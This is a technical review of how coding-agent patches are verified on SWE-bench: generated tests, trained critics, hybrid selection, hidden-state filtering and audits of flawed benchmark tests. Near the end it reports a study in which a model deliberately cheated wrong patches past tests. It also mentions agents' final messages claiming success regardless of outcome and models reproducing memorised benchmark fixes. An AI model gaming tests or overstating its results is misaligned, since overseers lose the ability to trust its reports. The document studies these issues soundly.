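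In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra in four set-ups to study its errors, and in each it wrote between 68 and 75 such programs for the 222 tasks. A program like this is equivalent to the bad-import test. It isn't toxic, because it gives no wrong patch an advantage. When a system is choosing among attempts, the program only leaves them tied, so a critic could still decide. As a filter for training data, however, it would discard every correct solution to the task.

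A program can also look secure by rejecting every patch, since that stops every attack. On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models wrote programs that accepted almost none of the attacks, yet some of these models had very low overall scores.

To see what caused the false rejections, Yin and colleagues read some of the programs and the records of how GPT-6 Astra had written them. Two programs for a Matplotlib issue allowed patches to change only certain folders. These did not include the folder that contains the code for three-dimensional charts, so both programs rejected all four valid patches. In a Django task, the agent checked its program against a sample fix that edited `query.py`. It kept repairing technical faults until the sample fix passed and a bad patch failed. None of its trial solutions edited an `__init__.py` file, so it never found out that its program would reject valid fixes that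 did.

Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing, in which the agent shows only that its program accepts the solution it had in mind. More trial solutions of the same kind would not reveal the fault. Neither would bad patches, since the program may reject them because of the unjustified rule and still appear to work. Like the rubric item that required a particular variable to be set before a particular call, the program treats one way of solving the issue as a requirement.

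More reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased its combined score (the two percentages added together, minus 100) on code tasks by 3.8 points in one agent program and 1.4 points in another, and its score over all tasks barely changed. Agents could run code in the task's environment only 20 times. On the 127 tasks that allowed this, high effort raised the number of attempts that used all 20 from 4 to 77 in one agent program and from 21 to 98 in the other. Some agents then submitted their program without having seen it accept a correct solution.

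The Matplotlib and Django cases show how false rejections can happen but not how common each cause is, because Yin and colleagues picked them to explain known failures. The ranking is also uncertain because each model wrote only one program per task in the main comparison. The percentages are not directly comparable with Jain and colleagues' results, because a VerifierBench program gives a single verdict and may inspect which files a patch changes, whereas the earlier scripts call the code and count passes. In both studies, though, automatically written checks often fail correct work, and the newer one shows that this remains true for much stronger models.

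Human-built graders had faults too. Before the experiment, Yin and colleagues audited the benchmarks' own grading programs and dropped three SWE-bench tasks. Because of one fault, the script gave full marks when it found no test results to count, so a patch that changed nothing passed.

### What a trained critic gains from the trajectory

The critic's graded scores seldom tie, but Jain and colleagues suspected that the critic judges the agent's description of its work more than the work itself. To test this, they trained separate critics on different parts of the record and compared how often each gave the right verdict and how often each chose a correct patch from 26 attempts.

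| What the critic reads | Accuracy (%) | Best@26 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8 | 41.4 |
| Patch only | 68.0 | 37.6 |

The critic in the middle row, which Jain and colleagues label "Traj. - Thoughts", read the agent's actions and the outputs of its commands but not its thoughts. The label could also mean the thoughts alone, but *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the paper's two lead authors, confirms the first reading. The difference matters because if a critic had reached 41.4% from the thoughts alone, it would have needed almost nothing besides the agent's commentary.

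On that reading, the table gives little support to the claim that critics rely heavily on thoughts. Giving critics the full trajectory instead of only the patch raised Best@26 by 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 tasks. The actions and outputs accounted for 3.8 of those points, and the thoughts added the other 1.4, or seven tasks. A difference that small could easily arise by chance when each critic has been trained only once.

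The accuracy results suggest the opposite, since the thoughts account for about three of the 3.8 points that the trajectory adds. This may be because accuracy, like AUC, rewards a critic for recognising hard issues. Long, confused reasoning may be a sign of a hard issue, but it is less useful for choosing among 26 attempts that all struggled with the same issue.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about what critics rely on. Each critic learned from the input it was given, so the critic without thoughts could learn to use other clues. Its good result shows that the thoughts are not essential, but the critic that saw them may still give them a lot of weight. The experiment also gives no sign that the thoughts or the trajectory mislead critics, since removing either one lowered the scores. If this material misled critics more often than it helped, removing it should have raised them.

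### What attention can show

Jain and colleagues also examined which parts of a trajectory the critic attended to. A language model calculates each new word from the text before it, and attention weights are numbers that set how much each earlier word contributes at a given step of the calculation. The researchers took the weights at the point where the critic gave its verdict, averaged them within a window moved along the trajectory, and looked at the windows with the highest averages.

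Jain and colleagues give the example of a failed attempt at a SymPy issue about maps between mathematical groups, which the critic wrongly judged to be correct. One of the two highest-scoring windows contained the closing summary, where the agent said it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases. The other began "Great! The fix works." Jain and colleagues conclude that a critic can treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness instead of assessing the code.

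The example is suggestive, but attention weights alone cannot establish this. A high weight means that information from a passage entered the calculation, but it does not show whether the passage moved the verdict towards YES or NO. The model has also already processed the earlier text when it reaches the closing summary, so its representation of the summary may carry information about the edits and test runs. Attention to the summary could therefore be an indirect way of using the patch.

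The evidence also comes from a single trajectory that the critic misjudged, with no correct attempt for comparison, and the closing passages might receive the highest weights in any trajectory. The paper's appendix shows the four highest-scoring windows for the same attempt. One includes output from a script the agent ran, which reported success for two test groups. This output records what the code did, although the agent wrote the script and chose what it would check. Trusting it would therefore be a different mistake from trusting the agent's enthusiasm.

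### Testing the effect of the agent's final message

A more direct way to test whether the agent's words sway a judge is to change the words, keep the patch the same and see whether the verdict changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) did this with prompted judges. It used 21 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program in which a model works only through the command line, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

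Each judge saw the issue and assessed every patch under three conditions, in random order: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message about it, and the patch with a final message the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message serves as a placebo. If any confident message made a judge more lenient, the unrelated one would too, so comparing the two message conditions isolates the effect of what the agent claimed about the patch.

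Li expected the agent's own message to lead judges to accept more wrong patches. The table shows how the message changed each judge's acceptance rate, in percentage points. The figures for wrong patches are based on about 820 patches per judge.

| Judge | Wrong patches: own message against none (95% interval) | Wrong patches: own message against unrelated message | Correct patches: own message against none |
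|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 (−4.2 to +1.0) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 (−2.8 to +1.7) | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 (−1.8 to +3.5) | +0.7 | −0.4 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three main estimates are in the opposite direction from Li's prediction. The intervals make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. For comparison, when Li gave the judges the same patch alone twice, the verdict changed for 8% to 12% of the patches. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through the study, and its partial results showed no clear effect either.

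An average near zero could hide effects that cancel out. With Gemini as the judge, the change in false acceptance ranged from a 20-point fall for one agent to an 11-point rise for another, more variation than chance would usually produce. Li treats this as exploratory because the other two judges showed no such pattern and each agent had only about 40 wrong patches.

Li's result is compatible with a trained critic that relies on the agent's thoughts, mainly because the two kinds of judge learned differently. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their critic on thousands of trajectories labeled with their outcomes. If confident thoughts tended to come before success in those examples, and hesitant ones before failure, the training would have strengthened that association, as it would for any clue that predicts the label. Li's judges were general models without that training, and they were shown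 a patch and asked whether it resolved an issue.

The two kinds of judge also read different amounts of the agent's writing. A trajectory contains the agent's thoughts from every step, including wrong turns, doubts and changes of plan, and these can differ a great deal between good and bad attempts. A final message is a short summary that the agent writes once it has decided to submit. If most of these messages claim success whether or not the patch works, a judge can learn little from them, and a capable judge may learn nothing that it could not see in the patch.

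An agent's final message may influence judges more when they have less else to inspect. Li cites Advani (2026), which found that confident closing messages did mislead judges of customer-service agents. A judge of a coding agent can compare the message with the code, but a judge of a customer-service agent has to work out from the conversation whether the customer's problem was solved.

Li's method could show how much trained critics rely on an agent's thoughts. A researcher would replace the thoughts in full trajectories with neutral or overconfident ones, keep the actions and outputs the same, and measure how much a trained critic's scores change. Jain and colleagues changed what the critic learned from, and Li changed what untrained judges read, so neither experiment measures this.

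Until someone runs that experiment, the case for hiding the whole trajectory from a critic, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with their judges, is weaker than the case for hiding only the thoughts. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, Best@26 fell by 5.2 points when the critic read only the patch, but by 1.4 points when it still saw the commands and their outputs without the agent's commentary.

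## How are the two scores combined, and what does it gain?

Generated tests often leave patches tied, and a critic sometimes ranks a wrong patch first. The hybrid verifier that Jain and colleagues published in April 2025 therefore uses the critic to discard unpromising patches, ranks the rest by their test results, and uses the critic again to break ties.

### The rule, term by term

Suppose an agent has made *K* attempts at an issue. Patch *k* has a critic's score *c*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a test score *t*ₖ, which is the number of generated tests it passes, or 0 if a rival does better on the existing tests. The hybrid score is

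*h*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *t*ₖ if *c*ₖ is among the *n* highest critic's scores, and −∞ otherwise,

and the system submits the patch with the highest *h*.

The −∞ works as a gate. A patch outside the critic's top *n* is out of the running, however many tests it passes.

The condition on existing tests is called a regression filter, because a regression is a working feature that a change breaks. It keeps the patches that fail the fewest existing tests, so a patch that fails one survives if every other patch fails at least one too. This is sensible, since an existing test may fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Jain and colleagues apply the filter after the gate. If they compared all *K* patches instead, the patch with the best result on existing tests might be one that the gate had removed. Every remaining patch would then have a test score of 0, and the generated tests would have no effect.

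Among the patches that are left, the sum ranks by tests. The number of tests passed is a whole number, and two critic's scores differ by less than 1. If patch X passes at least one more test than patch Y, then

*h*ₓ − *h*ᵧ ≥ 1 + (*c*ₓ − *c*ᵧ) > 0,

so X wins whatever the critic thinks of the two. The formula looks like a weighing of two opinions, but in effect it is a gate, then a ranking by tests, then a tie-break.

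This means only the order of the critic's scores matters, so a badly calibrated critic can work well in this hybrid if it ranks attempts at the same issue correctly.

Under this formula, if every generated test is broken, all the test scores are 0, and a patch that damages existing features is no longer at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues probably remove such patches outright in practice, because they also ran a version without generated tests, where the filter would otherwise have had no effect.

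### Four patches for one issue

Suppose an agent has produced four patches, and only patch B is correct. The testing agent has written ten tests, all four patches do equally well on the existing tests, and the gate keeps the three patches that the critic ranks highest.

| Patch | Critic's score | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score | Hybrid score after adding a toxic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
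| A | 0.91 | 6 | 6.91 | 7.91 |
| B (correct) | 0.84 | 8 | 8.84 | 8.84 |
| C | 0.80 | 8 | 8.80 | 9.80 |
| D | 0.30 | 9 | removed | removed |

Selecting by tests alone gives D, which passes nine tests but is wrong. Selecting by the critic's score alone gives A, which is also wrong. The hybrid removes D at the gate, ranks B and C above A because they pass more tests, and picks B, the correct patch, because its critic score is higher than C's.

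D passes more tests than B, so the script must contain at least one test that D passes and B fails. Since B is the only correct patch, that test is toxic. The gate makes it harmless here because the critic gives D a low score.

If we add an eleventh test that only B fails, C rises to 9.80 while B stays at 8.84, and the hybrid chooses C. The critic still scores B higher, but a gap in critic scores cannot outweigh a single test. Even if the critic gave B 0.99 and C 0.10, C would win by 9.10 to 8.99, as long as it stayed in the top three. The gate protects against a toxic test only when the critic ranks the patch that benefits from it outside the top three.

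The choice of *n* determines how much to trust the critic. With *n* = 1, the critic's scores alone determine the winner, which is A. With *n* = 2, C is also eliminated, and B wins with or without the extra toxic test. With *n* = 4, there is no gate, and D wins. A small *n* would be a poor choice, however, on an issue where the critic underrates the correct patch, because a patch eliminated by the gate cannot be recovered later.

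Jain and colleagues' project page describes the hybrid in the opposite order, with tests eliminating patches that do not work and the critic ranking the rest. The two orders can select different patches. If the test stage kept every patch that passed at least eight of the original ten tests, the critic would choose B from B, C and D. If it kept only the patches that passed the most tests, only D would remain. The later systems described here put the critic first, as the formula does.

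### Where the gain comes from

Jain and colleagues tried the rule on the same 26 attempts per task used for selection by the tests alone and by the critic alone. They also removed or replaced the rule's parts one at a time.

| How the patch is chosen | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4 |
| Critic alone | 42.8 |
| Tests alone | 43.7 |
| Hybrid without generated tests | 47.4 |
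| Hybrid with tests from Agentless | 48.8 |
| Hybrid without the gate | 49.8 |
| Full hybrid | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice | 64.4 |

The full hybrid closes 55% of the gap between a single attempt and always choosing a correct patch when the agent has written one, almost twice as much as either signal alone. Over a single attempt, tests add 9.3 points, the critic adds 8.4, and the hybrid adds 16.6, nearly the sum of the two. That would be expected if the tests and the critic mostly help on different tasks, but the totals alone cannot confirm this. The hybrid still submitted a wrong patch on 67 tasks for which the agent had written a correct one.

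More than half of the hybrid's lead over the critic comes from existing regression tests. Adding only the regression filter raised the critic's result by 4.5 points, to 47.4%. These tests can only catch patches that break existing behavior, which was evidently a common fault among the patches the critic scored highly.

Generated tests added the other 3.6 points. Jain and colleagues also tried the published Agentless tests in the same hybrid. A model wrote those tests from a prompt, without exploring the project or running anything, and they added 1.4 points. The trained testing agent's tests added 2.2 points more than the Agentless tests, or 11 more tasks.

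The gate added 1.2 points, a net gain of six tasks, which is small enough to be chance. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to toxic tests, and the way the rule works supports this. The gate changes the outcome only when it removes a patch that would have won. Such a patch must have scored higher on the tests than every patch in the critic's top *n*, because ties go to the patch the critic scored higher. So whenever the gate helps, a wrong patch had scored higher on the tests than every correct patch the critic kept.

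Adding tests helped more than adding patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts per issue raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. Each additional test can separate patches that would otherwise tie. A different number of testing runs probably also explains why the paper's main results give 49.4% for 16 attempts instead of 47.6%.

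In April 2025, Jain and colleagues could call their 51.0% the best result for any system built on an open model. By December 2025, Shum and colleagues' critic had reached 74.6% by choosing among attempts from a much stronger agent, without running any tests. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained in June 2026, using a critic in place of test results, solves 62.0%. OpenAI argued earlier in 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures what the strongest models can do. Jain and colleagues' experiment is still useful for its comparison of ways to choose from the same attempts.

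### The same recipe with a stronger agent

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) repeated the comparison three months later with a better agent. Together AI and the Agentica research group trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, using only reinforcement learning. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and solved 71.0% at least once in 16 attempts.

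The agent reached 57.9% when the hybrid chose from 8 attempts and 59.0% when it chose from 16. The hybrid closed 58% of the gap to a perfect choice, close to the 55% in the original experiment, even though the agent, critic and number of attempts were different. Together AI reports that tests alone and the critic alone each added more than 10 points, which puts both at 52% or above. The hybrid therefore beat either one by at most about seven points.

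Those results also show how quickly the gain runs out. Eight attempts brought 15.7 points, and the next eight brought 1.1.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the experiment in *LatentSift*, generating 16 new attempts per task with each agent and running the hybrid on them. They obtained 59.26% for DeepSWE, close to the published 59.0%, but only 46.56% for the R2E-Gym agent with its own critic, against a published 49.4%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that they generated a single set of tests per issue, while Jain and colleagues sampled the testing agent seven times. The original experiment had shown that extra testing runs help.

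### What it costs to choose

Han and colleagues set out to make the procedure cheaper. In their cascade, the critic reads all 16 trajectories and keeps half. The existing tests then eliminate some of the remaining patches, the generated tests eliminate more, and the critic's original scores are used to choose among those left.

For DeepSWE, writing the 16 candidate patches takes about 850,000 tokens per issue. Choosing among them takes more, about 1,035,000 tokens. The critic reads 827,000 of these because it goes through every trajectory in full, and generating tests takes the rest. In total, the system uses about 1.9 million tokens per issue, about 35 times as many as a single attempt, and solves about 17 more tasks in every hundred.

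The critic's share is high only because of the gate. Without the gate, the critic would have to read only the few patches still tied after the tests. The gate added 1.2 points in R2E-Gym's ablation, so most of the critic's reading contributes only a small part of the gain.

These token counts are only a rough measure of computing, because they count reading a token the same as writing one, and a critic's token the same as an agent's. DeepSWE's critic has 14 billion parameters and its agent has 32 billion, so the critic's true share of the computing is smaller than its share of the tokens. The counts also leave out the processor time for running tests.

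The figure for test generation is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report 244,300 tokens per run, nearly five times the length of an average DeepSWE attempt, whereas Jain and colleagues had written that testing runs usually take much less compute than attempts. But the testing agent learned from sessions of at most 20,000 tokens, so the higher count probably includes all the text that the agent reread at every step. If the 850,000 tokens for writing patches also included rereading, that figure would be several times larger, and the figure for verification would no longer come close to it.

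### Filtering with the agent's own internal states

LatentSift, Han and colleagues' method, replaces the critic's first reading with information that the agent's model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it computes a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that encodes information from the text so far. Programs normally discard these lists, but LatentSift uses them to guess which attempts went well.

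For each step of an attempt, the method averages the hidden states separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received. It then compares each average with the same averages from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories, all from projects outside the benchmark. The step's margin is the distance to the nearest failed example minus the distance to the nearest successful one, so a positive margin means that the step is closer to a success than to a failure.

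Weighting each margin by its step number gives later steps more influence on the average, because by then the agent has seen the results of its commands. If the margins at steps 0, 1 and 2 are −2, 1 and 3, the average is (0 × −2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 2.33, and step 0 has no influence. LatentSift ranks the attempts at the same issue separately on their reasoning, commands and results, scales the ranks from 0 to 1, and scores each attempt by its lowest rank. An attempt with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 scores 0.33, so an attempt needs a high rank on all three to score well.

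The filter's other part is a small scoring function trained on the same stored trajectories. LatentSift also ranks attempts at the same issue by this function's scores, averages the two ranks, and keeps the better half of the attempts. Because the ranking is within each issue, an attempt gets no advantage from belonging to an easy issue.

The cascade has one other change: the critic now reads only the patches that survive the tests, about four per issue. Han and colleagues compared this modified cascade with four critics in the original cascade, using the same attempts for every method. In the table, CWM is an open 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved with 16 attempts, followed by the number of verification tokens per issue, in thousands.

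| Method for the first cut | DeepSWE agent | R2E-Gym agent | CWM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's critic | 59.26 (1,035) | 49.70 (599) | 54.21 (930) |
| R2E-Gym's critic | 57.95 (982) | 46.56 (600) | 53.51 (945) |
| Critic trained on matched pairs | 58.75 (1,038) | 48.38 (599) | 53.11 (926) |
| AgentPRM | 59.76 (1,023) | 46.56 (587) | 53.31 (910) |
| LatentSift | 60.06 (392) | 47.73 (305) | 54.21 (467) |

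LatentSift cuts verification tokens by 49% to 62% compared with each agent's usual critic. For DeepSWE, the reduction is about a third when the tokens for writing the patches are included. Test generation accounts for three quarters of the verification tokens LatentSift still uses on the R2E-Gym agent.

The evidence that LatentSift chooses better attempts than other critics is weak. On the DeepSWE agent, it leads DeepSWE's own critic by 0.8 points (four tasks) and AgentPRM by 0.3 points (one or two tasks), and Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On the R2E-Gym agent, it is two points behind DeepSWE's critic, and on a smaller 14-billion-parameter version of that agent it solves 42.95%, against 43.28% for the original cascade. With four attempts per issue instead of sixteen, it is slightly behind the usual critic on all three agents. Overall, LatentSift chooses about as well as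 the other critics and uses much less compute.

Two of the critics in the table were attempted improvements that brought little or no gain. The matched-pairs critic learned only from pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task. In the cascade, it did worse than DeepSWE's ordinary critic on every agent. Han and colleagues took AgentPRM, a critic designed for agents that shop and browse on the web, and retrained it on coding trajectories. On the R2E-Gym agent, it scored 46.56%, the same as R2E-Gym's critic.

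Replacing R2E-Gym's critic with DeepSWE's while keeping the same tests added 3.1 points on the R2E-Gym agent's attempts, more than twice what the gate added in the original ablation. The critic's quality therefore still matters in a hybrid, even though the tests take priority over it.

### An easy first cut

Han and colleagues also evaluated the first cut separately, measuring how often the retained half still contained a correct patch when the full set had one. For 16 attempts by DeepSWE, the critic's cut kept a correct patch on 97.44% of such tasks, LatentSift's on 97.72%, and random selection on 93.19%. An agent that solves an issue at all often does so several times, so even a random cut rarely removes every correct patch.

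An even simpler rule, which takes almost no compute, keeps the attempts with the fewest steps, since the agent has often gotten lost in a long attempt. With the later stages unchanged, this rule solved 47.60% of the tasks for the R2E-Gym agent, compared with 47.73% for LatentSift and 46.56% for the critic that read every trajectory. For DeepSWE, it solved 58.39%, 1.7 points below LatentSift and 0.9 below the same critic.

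The hidden states carry some information beyond length, at least for DeepSWE. Comparing attempts only with the stored failures gave 59.86%, almost as good as the full method, while comparing them only with the stored successes gave 58.05%. Similarity to past failures appears to be more useful than similarity to past successes, perhaps because failed attempts are more alike than successful ones.

Most of the remaining loss occurs after LatentSift's filter. If the ceiling for these attempts is near the 71% that Together AI measured for the same agent, the filter loses correct patches on fewer than two tasks in every hundred. The tests and the final tie-break then lose about nine more. A better filter can therefore save money but hardly improve the result.

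The method also needs the model's internal states, which developers can access for open models but not for commercial ones reached over the internet. Anyone using a commercial agent could make fewer attempts instead. With 8 attempts per issue, the original DeepSWE cascade solved 57.10% of the tasks and would use roughly 1.05 million tokens in all, less than the 1.24 million LatentSift uses with 16 attempts.

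### Checking during the attempt, and doing without a critic

Two papers from October 2026 use computing differently. One of them, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), verifies actions during the attempt. At each step, a model judges whether it is worth sampling several possible next actions and having a verifier choose among them, based on how uncertain the agent seems, how important the step is and how much harm a bad action could do. The first real edit to the code and the closing claim that the work is finished count as important, while reading a nearby file usually would not. Avoiding a mistake at one of these steps may reduce the number of complete attempts needed, which also leaves fewer for a critic to read.

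*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also treats selection as the bottleneck, because its agent already writes correct patches for far more issues than any one strategy submits. Its selection procedure uses no critic. It runs the script that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug, once with the patch and once without it. The patch scores 1.0 if the two runs confirm that it made the difference, and 1.2 if the existing tests also still pass and the script runs the changed lines.

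Running the script without the patch takes little compute and filters out several kinds of useless test. A script that passes on the old code and one that crashes before it reaches the function both give the same result with and without the patch, so neither earns any points. The scoring is also more lenient than R2E-Gym's. A failed existing test lowers a patch's score by 0.2 points here, on the assumption that the test was already failing, whereas in R2E-Gym it can remove the patch's whole test score.

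Without a critic, however, the procedure has no graded score for ranking patches that pass every check. With the no-crash test from the `kernS` example, the correct repair and the patch that returns 0 would both score 1.2.

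## When tests and critics disagree, which is right?

When two patches pass different numbers of tests, the hybrid verifier prefers the one that passes more, regardless of the critic's scores. That rule makes sense only if the tests are usually right when they disagree with the critic. If a patch passes the tests and the critic rejects it, either the tests missed a fault or the critic was too strict. In the opposite case, either the critic missed a fault or the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't require.

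A bug in PHP shows how tests can miss a fault in a patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in `range()`, a function that builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty list as an endpoint, made the program read text that wasn't there. The developers corrected the check that decides whether the endpoints are text. A more defensive patch raises an error if either endpoint is not text when the code is about to read it as text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows calls that mix numbers and text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, and the defensive patch rejects that call. Only the test that the developers added with their fix catches the fault. Without that test, a critic familiar with PHP's rules would be right to reject the defensive patch, while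 another critic might accept it because it looks careful.

### How often judges and tests disagree

Li also counted disagreements between prompted judges and tests in the September 2026 study that measured the effect of agents' final messages. The judged patches came from 35 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which all used mini-SWE-agent but differed in model, settings or program version. Li drew 250 issues from the benchmark and used each submission's recorded test results as the reference.

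The three judges saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the trajectory or the tests. Each gave a short rationale, a verdict and a probability. The prompt defined a patch as resolving an issue if it fixes the problem as the maintainers would expect, passes the issue's tests and leaves existing features working. The judges therefore had to predict test results as well as assess the fix.

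All three judges returned verdicts on 8,743 patches. Li computed error rates separately for each submission because they vary widely with the agent's strength. The table gives the median rates across the 35 submissions. The last column applies those medians to a hypothetical agent that submits 100 patches, 60 of which pass the tests.

| Judge | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) | Disagreements in 100 patches |
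|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 9.6 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0 | 13.1 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0 | 22.2 | 29 |

A judge that accepted every patch from the invented agent would disagree with the tests 40 times, only somewhat more than the real judges do. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three, accepts far fewer failed patches than the others but rejects about twice as many passing ones, so it has only slightly fewer disagreements in total.

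The judges also differ in how they disagree with the tests. About 26 of Gemini's 32 disagreements are failed patches that it accepted. GPT-6 Sol's disagreements are split almost equally between failed patches it accepted and passing patches it rejected, at 16 and 13. Every judge rejected the 271 empty patches among the failures, so the judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches that contained code than of failed patches overall.

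### A third model as referee

These error rates are calculated as if the tests were always right. To check whether they are, Li asked a fourth model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of the patches. For each one, it read the issue, the maintainers' fix, their changes to the tests, the list of tests that must pass and the agent's patch. It did not see whether the patch had passed or what the judges had decided.

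Li sampled up to five patches per submission for each kind of disagreement between the tests and the majority verdict of the three judges. For comparison, Li also sampled up to two patches per submission from each group where all three judges agreed with the tests.

| Sampled patches | Number | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests, most judges accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
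| Passed the tests, most judges rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, all judges rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, all judges accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

If GPT-5.5's verdicts are correct, the tests were right on about three quarters of the failed patches that the judges accepted, but on only about half of the passing patches that the judges rejected. A judge's rejection of a passing patch is therefore much better evidence against the tests than its acceptance of a failed one. The 95% intervals for how often the tests were wrong are 17.8% to 30.2% for the failed patches and 41.8% to 56.5% for the passing ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

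GPT-5.5's verdicts don't settle which side was right. Like the judges, it is a language model, and OpenAI made both it and two of the three judges, so it may make the same mistakes. It also ran no code, and seeing the maintainers' fix could have biased it against patches that solve the problem differently. Comparing a patch with the developers' fix can give a very different result from testing it. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report that agents stopped 74% of Linux kernel crashes at the first attempt, but a model judged only about 20% of their patches equivalent to the developers' fix. That model required the same structure and logic, so a patch it judged different could still be correct.

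On the other hand, reading the required tests may have made GPT-5.5 more likely to agree with them. The net effect of these biases is unknown. Li prepared all 489 sampled patches for blind review by two people, but neither had labeled any by the latest revision.

The percentages also can't be averaged into an overall error rate for the tests. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 131 of the 489 patches, or 26.8%, but Li deliberately filled the sample with disputed cases. Suppose that among 1,000 patches, 220 fail the tests but most judges accept them, 70 pass but most judges reject them, and the judges agree with the tests on the other 710. With the rates in the table, the tests would be wrong on about 51, 34 and 21 of these patches, or 11% of the total. This figure is rough because the sample left out patches on which only two of the three judges agreed with the tests, and the error rate for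 those is probably higher than 2.9%.

Li used a similar weighting to estimate how much of the judges' apparent error came from the tests. For every patch, Li estimated the probability that its test result was wrong, then used these probabilities to recompute the judges' false acceptance rates. Averaged over the submissions, the rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. This suggests that most of the false acceptances were the judges' mistakes, although the calculation relies on GPT-5.5's judgments and on assumptions about the groups Li did not sample.

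### Tests that reject correct patches

For 18 of the 41 failed patches that GPT-5.5 defended, it wrote that the tests might require more than the issue did. Engineers found the same fault on a larger scale when OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

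At least 59.4% of these problems had flaws. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to use type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests stop with an import error before they check anything.

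Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three faults in SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function. The agent sees only the issue about the third fault, where the function misses the root 0. The tests cover all three, so an agent can do everything the issue asks and still fail.

In both cases, a critic that accepts the patch is right and the tests are wrong. No critic could predict the failure, because neither the issue nor the patch reveals the required name or the other two faults. Each such acceptance still counts as an error when the critic is scored against the benchmark's results.

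Li's data contain a pattern that fits this explanation. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed patch when few of the other submissions had solved the same issue. Li estimated that the acceptance rate for failed patches would be 38 to 48 points lower, depending on the judge, on an issue that every other submission solved than on one that none did. Adjusting for the submission and the project reduced the difference to 20 to 24 points. If an issue's tests require an unstated name, nearly every agent fails, however good its patch. But hard issues could produce the same pattern, because agents often fail them with wrong patches whose faults are difficult to see, and Li's data can't separate the two explanations.

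### What the audit means for results on SWE-bench Verified

The flaws affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the problems that OpenAI did not audit are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

Tests that expect a name the issue never states mostly lower the highest score a verifier can reach. If every attempt at an issue fails because of such a name, Pass@k falls and every verifier loses the same task. Comparisons between verifiers on the same attempts are therefore sounder than the absolute scores. But they can still be skewed if one attempt out of sixteen happens to use the expected name, because a verifier then gets credit for choosing that patch and none for choosing an equally good one. The gate in Jain and colleagues' hybrid gained only six tasks, so a few such cases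 could matter.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on parts of the benchmark. In one Django problem, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and wrote code to match. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. So when an issue's tests are too narrow, the one passing attempt may come from a model that remembered the answer. Li's judges may have seen the issues and fixes too, which could make them look more accurate on this benchmark than they would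 on a new bug.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but that benchmark had similar problems. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The benchmark's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan had a model try to cheat on 100 tasks from the repaired version, it got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of them.

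OpenAI's audit doesn't show how often tests accept wrong patches, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and lenient tests make a problem easier to pass.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

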